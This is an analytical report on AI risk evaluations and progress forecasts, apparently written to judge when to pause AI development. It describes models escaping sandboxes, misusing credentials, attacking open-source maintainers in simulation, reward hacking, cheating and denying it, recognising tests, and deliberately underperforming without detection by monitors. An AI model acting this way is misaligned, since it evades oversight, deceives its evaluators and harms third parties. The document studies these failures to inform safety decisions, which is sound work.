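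Laboratory tests of the same tendency show large improvements. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine them. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

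OpenAI found a smaller improvement when it compared Astra's conduct with GPT-5.6 Sol's in Astra's system card (2026), a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Over 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one case, Astra took a password-like credential and used it to read people's messages.

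Astra did worse than Sol in a different test. AISI tested in a simulation whether the models would attack the maintainers of open-source software without being told to. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, The Next Web reported in September. Both results can be right, because a falling rate of misbehaviour does not by itself mean that the danger is falling. Astra seems to misbehave less often on ordinary tasks, but it is a much better hacker, so when it does misbehave it can finish attacks that would have defeated Sol.

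Rates also differ greatly between companies. The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives Gray Swan's December rates as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Astra figure comes from 25 test scenarios, so the exact ranking of the best models means little, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between the best and the worst.

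In July, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The tests predate the releases of Astra and Mythos 5.2, and perhaps the best current models would do better. But a pause has to start early enough for the most dangerous system in use, which may come from a company with a much worse record than the developers of those models.

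### The companies' overall ratings

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It defined this as the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and it left out cases in which people intend the harm. As late as 24 July, in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic was still describing the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. (Alignment is the match between what a model does and what its developers intend, and misalignment is the lack of one.)

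Three weeks later, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The report covers Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic explained in September that the change reflected greater uncertainty after the cyber incidents. It had learned that its earlier confidence was too high, though the model had not become more dangerous. A government that had used the July rating to decide against a pause would have relied on a judgement that lasted three weeks.

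In its September summary, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", but gives no number for either. Two people could therefore accept the rating while assuming probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

Anthropic bases the rating on eight claims. Three of them are that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely to affect everything a model does. It supports the third with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" if they fail for different reasons, but that conclusion is much weaker if a single problem, such as a model that behaves well whenever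 somebody is checking, would make several of them fail. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic published the report before it had reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident, which involved Mythos 5. The claim about known misalignment therefore did not take those transcripts into account.

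Outsiders have checked these ratings, but not very thoroughly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disagreed with the company, finding that it had not adequately supported its February argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

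Ratings can also be wrong because nobody notices that a safeguard is off. Anthropic uses filters to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on 133 million of its contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company disclosed the gap in August and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Anthropic therefore published its February ratings without knowing that a main safeguard was missing from part of its work.

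Anthropic also rates the risk from AI that automates AI research, which affects how soon stronger and possibly more dangerous models arrive. In September it rated this risk "low" because, it said, Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers in ability and METR's outside tests supported this. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that after this estimate Anthropic could no longer say with confidence that Mythos 5.2 stays below the company's threshold for automated research. His objection is serious but not conclusive, because METR's figure refers to a different internal model, though one he considers reasonably close in ability.

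Outsiders may also know little about a company's most capable system, because the company may not have released it. In August, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Even if only employees use such a model, it can still misbehave or be stolen.

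Even for released models, outside testing depends on the developers' consent. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI gets early access under voluntary agreements and wrote in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The institute has since tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release and begun work on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But its published results on Zero Energy, its hardest test, cover only OpenAI's models.

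## Why test results do not give a probability of catastrophe

To choose a date for a pause, a government would want to know the chance that current models cause a catastrophe in a given month. Tests mostly show what a model can do. For example, Astra has a Critical rating in cybersecurity, which OpenAI defines by the attacks a model can carry out. A model could reach that level whether it attacks someone every day or never.

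### From capability to monthly risk

Suppose tests show that a model can break into well-defended companies. To work out the monthly chance of catastrophe, someone would also need to know how often the model, or a person using it, would try, in what settings, how often safeguards would fail, and how often the damage would be catastrophic. Researchers have some data on all of these except the last.

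The best data on how often a model misbehaves come from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI took past requests from its own employees, had Astra respond to each, and used another AI to imitate the software Astra was working with. Astra received 34 serious flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It received none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

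A test that finds no such actions does not rule out many of them in use, because companies run their models on so many tasks. After 54,218 tasks without such an action, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 18,000. If customers gave Astra a million similar tasks a day, that rate would mean 55 such actions a day, though the true number could also be zero. OpenAI warns that the simulation does not directly measure safety among outside customers, whose tasks differ from its employees'. The simulation also does not cover people who want to do harm, and no test of a model can show how many of them there are.

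The rate also depends heavily on the setting. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI made it more explicit that the internet was off limits, the rate fell by a factor of 30, to 2 of 500 runs. (AISI's later figure of 29.2% presumably comes from a different version of the test.) Predicting the rate in real use would require knowing how often customers give vague instructions to agents with internet access.

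Good data exist on how well safeguards resist a few kinds of attack. Gray Swan used 1,810 known attacks to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and similar material could make Astra act against its user. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try more than 15 times and invent new attacks. These results also apply only when the safeguards are switched on, and Anthropic's biological filters were sometimes off.

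Nobody has data on how often a successful attack would become a catastrophe, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Aviation regulators can compare near misses with crashes because they have long records of both. The attack on Hugging Face may have been a near miss, but nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe.

Estimating the monthly probability of catastrophe would mean multiplying the number of attempts that month by the share that get past the safeguards and by the share of those that end in catastrophe. If each of these three numbers could be ten times too high or too low, the estimate could be a thousand times too high or too low.

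### Tests that a model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". Needham and colleagues measured it in 2025 by showing nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asking which were which. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the best model scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Humans scored 0.996. All the models guessed "test" too often, sometimes mistaking real use for a test.

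Models can sometimes recognize a test without being asked whether it is one, which is different from picking out tests on request. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the deception-testing group Apollo Research, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that this unprompted recognition had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. He also described experiments in which a model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they strengthened it. Because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, these experiments are better evidence than a correlation that awareness affects behavior.

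By 2026 a much higher figure was in circulation. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) said that Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time, and that the testers had told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe. OpenAI's system card confirms the first claim for one set of tests at one setting:

| Tests of GPT-6 Astra | Share of runs in which its reasoning mentioned a test |
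|---|---|
| Apollo Research, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| Apollo Research, next setting down | 41.1% |
| OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding tasks | 9.6% |

The second claim is a little too broad, because Apollo's conclusion covers only what its own tests could show. Apollo had three days with Astra and saw low rates of misbehaviour. Given the short time and the model's high awareness, it concluded that these rates were not substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned. AISI, by contrast, easily found misbehaviour.

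Apollo had run into the same problem in January with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a forum post by Ivanov. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. So the problem affects more than one company and is probably getting worse.

More realistic tests help. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's older tests as tests 99.72% of the time, and that a newer method that simulates real use lowered the rate sharply. OpenAI also compared the simulation's predictions with what happened after release, and they differed by a factor of ten or more in only one case. This is about the best validation any of these tests has had. A method that is usually right to within a factor of ten is useful, but it is still a crude way to estimate a small probability.

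There is also some evidence that Astra doesn't behave better only because it thinks it is being tested. When OpenAI set aside every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models internally represent the difference between tests and real use, and that researchers can detect this without asking the model. This is useful because a question about tests may make a model think of them.

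Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking exercises might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they aren't real, AISI's results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. AISI did not yet know whether Astra behaves this way. It would be unwise to assume that it does, because in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before they acted outside their task.

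### Reasoning that reveals less

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI models to read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, mostly because it is shorter and omits more of the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also has much more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI asked several models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. Among samples of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

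This matters most when a developer wants to know whether a model is hiding an ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests deliberately, the model could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect that behaviour. A developer can learn little from the model's actions, because deliberate failure can look exactly like genuine failure.

Outright sabotage is easier to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its services, a specialised monitor that could see both reasoning and actions caught almost all of it. OpenAI's everyday monitoring did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided setting off its most urgent alarm. OpenAI takes the trend seriously, although most of these findings come from tests that instructed the model to evade detection. Such tests show that it can, but they give little evidence of how often it would do so without being told to.

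Less informative reasoning also makes the figures in the previous section somewhat less reliable. OpenAI counted misbehaviour in the 54,218 tasks using a monitor that judged the models' reasoning, so some of Astra's measured improvement over Sol may come from reasoning that mentions less. The evaluation awareness figures of 9.6% and 50.6% also depend on what the reasoning mentions, so they are best read as minimums for how often Astra suspected a test.

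### Tests that are too easy, and who runs them

A test shows the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some of it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at building attacks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A model twice as good would get the same score. OpenAI has retired two of its tests of resistance to hidden instructions because recent models do too well on them. Another test, Zero Energy, had the same problem after one round of testing.

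Scores below 100% are hard to interpret too, because they depend on how testers set up the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Testers who ran only the standard version would have underestimated what the model could do with better software around it.

Testers can also disagree about the same model. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did little better than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own biology tests, and that two leading experts found it weak at thinking up threats. Among outside firms, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. He may be right, but these testers were probably measuring somewhat different skills, which would explain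 much of the disagreement even if the model hid no ability.

Developers run most of these tests themselves. They have the best access to their models, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that make Astra look harder to supervise. Six days after the release, it added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable. But the company chose the tests, gave Apollo its three days and decided whether the results were good enough to launch a product it wanted to sell.

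A developer's conclusion can also be right when its evidence is weak. In April, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk from misalignment, and argued that its assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. A reviewer at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI, agreed with both conclusions, though "substantially on priors", meaning largely because of what he believed before seeing Anthropic's evidence. He thought the evidence for the assessment's reliability was often weak. People who started with different beliefs could reasonably stay worried after reading the same report.

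### How much one passed test should change the estimate

A numerical example shows why prior beliefs matter. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) imagines a test for a system that may cause a catastrophe when it is launched. If the probability of catastrophe is r, the system fails the test with probability r and passes with probability 1 − r. Before the test, r is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, so its average is 50%.

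The arithmetic that follows is an illustration based on those assumptions, and none of the results is an estimate for a real model.

Suppose the system passes once. Safe systems pass more often than dangerous ones, so each possible risk now gets a weight equal to its chance of passing, 1 − r. The new average is

Σ r(1 − r) / Σ (1 − r) = 0.685 / 3.5 ≈ 20%

Now suppose the system recognises half of all tests and always passes those. Its chance of passing rises to 1 − r/2. A system with a 99% chance of causing a catastrophe used to pass only 1% of the time, and now it passes 50.5% of the time. After one pass the average is

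Σ r(1 − r/2) / Σ (1 − r/2) = 2.092 / 5.25 ≈ 40%

The table continues the calculation, assuming that recognising one test doesn't affect the chance of recognising the next.

| Result | Average risk if the system never recognises a test | Average risk if it recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 50% | 50% |
| One pass | 20% | 40% |
| Two passes | 12% | 31% |
| Four passes | 7% | 19% |
| One failure and no passes | 80% | 80% |

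Four passes on the weaker test provide about as much evidence as one pass on the better test. If the system recognised every test, no number of passes would move the estimate from 50%.

The starting beliefs matter just as much. Someone who was sure that the risk was 1%, 5% or 20%, and thought each equally likely, would start with an estimate of 8.7% and end at 7.9% after the system passed the better test. Two people could see the same system pass the same test and correctly calculate estimates of 8% and 20%.

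Bostrom's calculation is possible because he assumes that the chance of failing a test equals the chance of catastrophe. Nobody knows how the two are related in real tests such as Apollo's or Zero Energy. If a model passes 95% of its tests, we can't infer that it has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, or any other specific chance.

### What imperfect tests are still good for

One could reply that a government doesn't need an exact probability, and that imperfect tests can still rank models and reveal clear danger. This is largely right. In the table, one failure raises the estimate to 80% whether or not the system recognises half its tests. A system that always behaves when it recognises a test can fail only when it doesn't, so the failure counts in full. (It would count for less if the system had misbehaved because it thought nothing was real.)

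Bostrom says his test usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk but is better at separating "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible". Tests of ability are particularly good at showing danger. A model can fail a hacking test on purpose, but unless it cheats, it can't pass a hard one without being good at hacking. OpenAI did not need a monthly probability of catastrophe to act on what it learned about Astra's hacking. Rodriguez recounts that it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and test further.

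Ranking models by their test results is useful when the differences are large. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But newer models seem to recognise more tests, which could explain part of such a gap. A ranking also can't show whether the safer of two models is safe enough. Astra could be much better behaved than Sol and still be too dangerous to run, or Sol could have been safe enough already.

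Test results give stronger grounds for pausing than for continuing. A bad enough failure can justify a pause even if nobody knows the probability of catastrophe. But most people deciding whether to pause are looking at a model that has passed most of its tests, and those passes are much weaker evidence about what to do.

### The probabilities people state instead

Without a measured hazard, people rely on judgement. Gan cites three widely differing estimates: medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and 75% from the AI Futures Project.

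These figures are for different events. Grace and colleagues asked about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% when they asked about AI in general and 10% when they specified that humans had failed to control it, even though the second event is part of the first and so can't be more likely. Different researchers answered each version, so they didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but the gap suggests that many answers were rough impressions. Samotsvety's figure is for an AI takeover by 2100. The AI Futures Project's figure covers only the takeoff period and assumes that developers go through it at full speed.

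The 75% is conditional on a full-speed takeoff. Someone could accept it, put the chance of such a takeoff by 2100 at one in three, and see no danger in any other future. Their overall probability by 2100 would be 25%, the same as Samotsvety's. If they instead put the chance of a full-speed takeoff at one in fifteen, their overall probability would be 5%. So people with very different overall probabilities may agree about how dangerous a full-speed takeoff would be and disagree about how likely it is.

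None of the three figures is a probability of catastrophe this month. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 25% would mean a hazard of about 0.0003 a month. Spread evenly over an 18-month takeoff, 75% would mean a hazard of 0.077 a month, about 240 times as high. The hazard wouldn't be even over either period, because it depends on how capable the models are. In Gan's scenario it rises about 250-fold during the takeoff period. Someone who accepted both figures would still need to know how close the takeoff period is to estimate the hazard in December 2026.

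## How fast AI is advancing and how widely forecasts differ

Judging how close the takeoff period is requires knowing how soon AI will be able to do the work of the people who build it. Researchers have measured how quickly models improve and have tried to measure how much the models already speed up research. Forecasters have used such evidence to predict dates ranging from 2027 to 2050.

### Time horizons

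The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. If a model's 50% time horizon is 16 hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take these professionals 16 hours. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

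METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a human a time t is roughly

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. With these two values b is 1, and the curve then predicts 95% success only on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. These last two numbers are extrapolations, since METR has too few short tasks to measure such high success rates well.

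In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main problem with these systems. He is right if the question is whether a model could run a research programme by itself. Reliability matters less for hacking, because an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success.

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) made the first estimate of the trend, finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR published a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Most later estimates are about four months. Poleg, who tracks METR's results, lists a fitted doubling time of 129 days since 2023.

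METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable. To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more. With so few, one or two extra successes can move the estimate by many hours. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.6, two months older, ran from 5 to 66. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, also depended heavily on how the testers detected and scored runs in which the model had cheated.

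Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR itself says its human times are probably too long, because its testers lack the background of someone who does that work every day. Overestimating these times affects the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. If every task took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same.

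On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

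The models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next is a large part of research, so a long time horizon on checkable tasks may be weak evidence of when AI can replace researchers.

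### From a work week to a working month

Models' horizons would have to double about 3.4 times to grow from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to a working month, or 167 hours. Growing from a 40-hour week to a working month would take log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.1 doublings.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours | From 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 8 months |
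| 196 days | 22 months | 13 months |

The last column gives dates between March and October 2027 when counted from Astra's release in early September 2026, if the 40-hour figure is right. METR's interval for Mythos Preview's horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours, so growth from that horizon to a working month could take anywhere from 5 to 28 months. The 40-hour figure probably has a wide interval too.

These differences are large compared with the proposed pauses. The 2023 open letter asked for six months, which is less than the gap between the fastest and slowest rows of the last column. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by 46 to 77% during Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days and roughly triples in six months. A government that started a pause six months late would face much stronger models than it had planned for.

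Nobody knows of a horizon at which danger begins, and a working month is just a convenient round length. OpenAI judged Astra's hacking to be at its Critical level when the model's horizon was about a work week, but the model was still poor at designing evaluations. A single number for software tasks can't locate the thresholds for hacking, biology and research all at once.

### A steadier index

The research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number. This averaging makes it less sensitive to a few long tasks, and it has been steadier than the time horizon. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's September figures.

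The two measures agree fairly well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, fourteen points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from models in METR's own sample.

The steady rise since 2024 followed an earlier acceleration. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared how well different curves fit four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including its own index and METR's time horizon. It attributed the acceleration to models that write out their reasoning.

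The combined revenue of frontier AI companies is also growing at an increasing rate, but this doesn't by itself show that individual companies are growing faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's growth rate increased.

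### Success on real research tasks

Naam objects to the steep curves mainly because they come from tests, while data from inside the companies are much less impressive. He calculates that on real research tasks, AI reaches 80% success only on work that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the capability index and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

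He also argues that the real horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters predicted. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI figures that show fast improvement on longer work.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
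| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both descriptions can be right. Fitting METR's type of curve to these four percentages, with each range treated as a single length near its middle, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. Over the same period, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The models became much more likely to complete hard tasks but only slightly more likely to complete easy ones.

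This is a rough calculation from four numbers. The 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, though the October value happens to match Naam's. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since people tend to give an assistant harder work as it improves.

The gap is easier to explain at a 50% success rate than at 80%. Two hours is a twentieth of a 40-hour week, but Naam notes that an expert in a field may finish METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, which would account for most of the gap at 50%. A good part of the gap would remain at 80%, probably because real work has vague instructions and unclear goals.

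Which curve is the better guide for a pause depends on how reliable agents must be before they speed up AI research. The steep curve is better if it's enough for agents to complete half of the day-long jobs they are given, with a researcher throwing away the failures. Naam's flat curve is better if research speeds up only when nobody has to check the work.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, past doubling times will overestimate future ones. Anthropic publishes one measure of AI's role in its research. In September, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

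The share of work Claude does doesn't directly measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller because people have to check what it does.

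To measure the speed directly, METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published their report on 5 November. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The rate went from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

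METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress has sped up by 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. If Naam's rule of five points per doubling of task length still held, a gain of 29 points a year would mean a doubling every two months, and task length would grow from a work week to a working month in a little over four months.

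That would be a very short time in which to organise a pause, but there are good reasons to be careful with the estimate:

- Under other assumptions about how difficult the test questions are, 凤凰网 reports, METR got speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. At 1.1 there would be almost nothing to explain.
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes from METR's own list of limits. METR adds that its figure could also prove too low if automation of more research tasks speeds things up further.
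- Naam points out that Anthropic spent part of this period catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speedup would show others how to go faster. He also said AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it is "hard to say exactly how much". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown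 calls, research group says* reports that METR said Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. A government that relied on that report would have overestimated how much time it had.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are less useful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a separate METR survey, people estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

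Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

An open test found much smaller effects. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs them about $2,500 in labour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve on the record of March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour should gain about 4%. However, volunteers had already made the easy improvements, and the models tested are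 older than those Anthropic now uses.

Those internal models also make public measurements out of date. METR learned that Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. A government that tracked only released models would base the timing of its pause on systems several months behind those used for research.

### What forecasters expect

METR's report on Anthropic changed several forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, even if it could have the best human team in the world. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this in 2027 at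 a little below 50%.

Forecasts from earlier in the year point to much later dates, and they are for different milestones. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record, when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and for the "first general AI system".

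| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that makes human researchers dispensable | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November | The same | Below 50% in 2027; surprised if nothing close by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, April–May | AI better than strong professionals in all desk jobs | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
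| AI experts, April–May | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. An AI could take over AI research years before it outperformed good lawyers, teachers and diplomats, so someone could consistently accept the dates in both the first and last rows. But definitions seem unlikely to explain the whole twenty-year gap, because most people who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 also expect those researchers to improve AI at everything else soon afterwards.

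The last two rows assume that the event happens before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. The date by which the event is more likely than not must therefore be later than 2050. But the panel answered before Astra and METR's report, and the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

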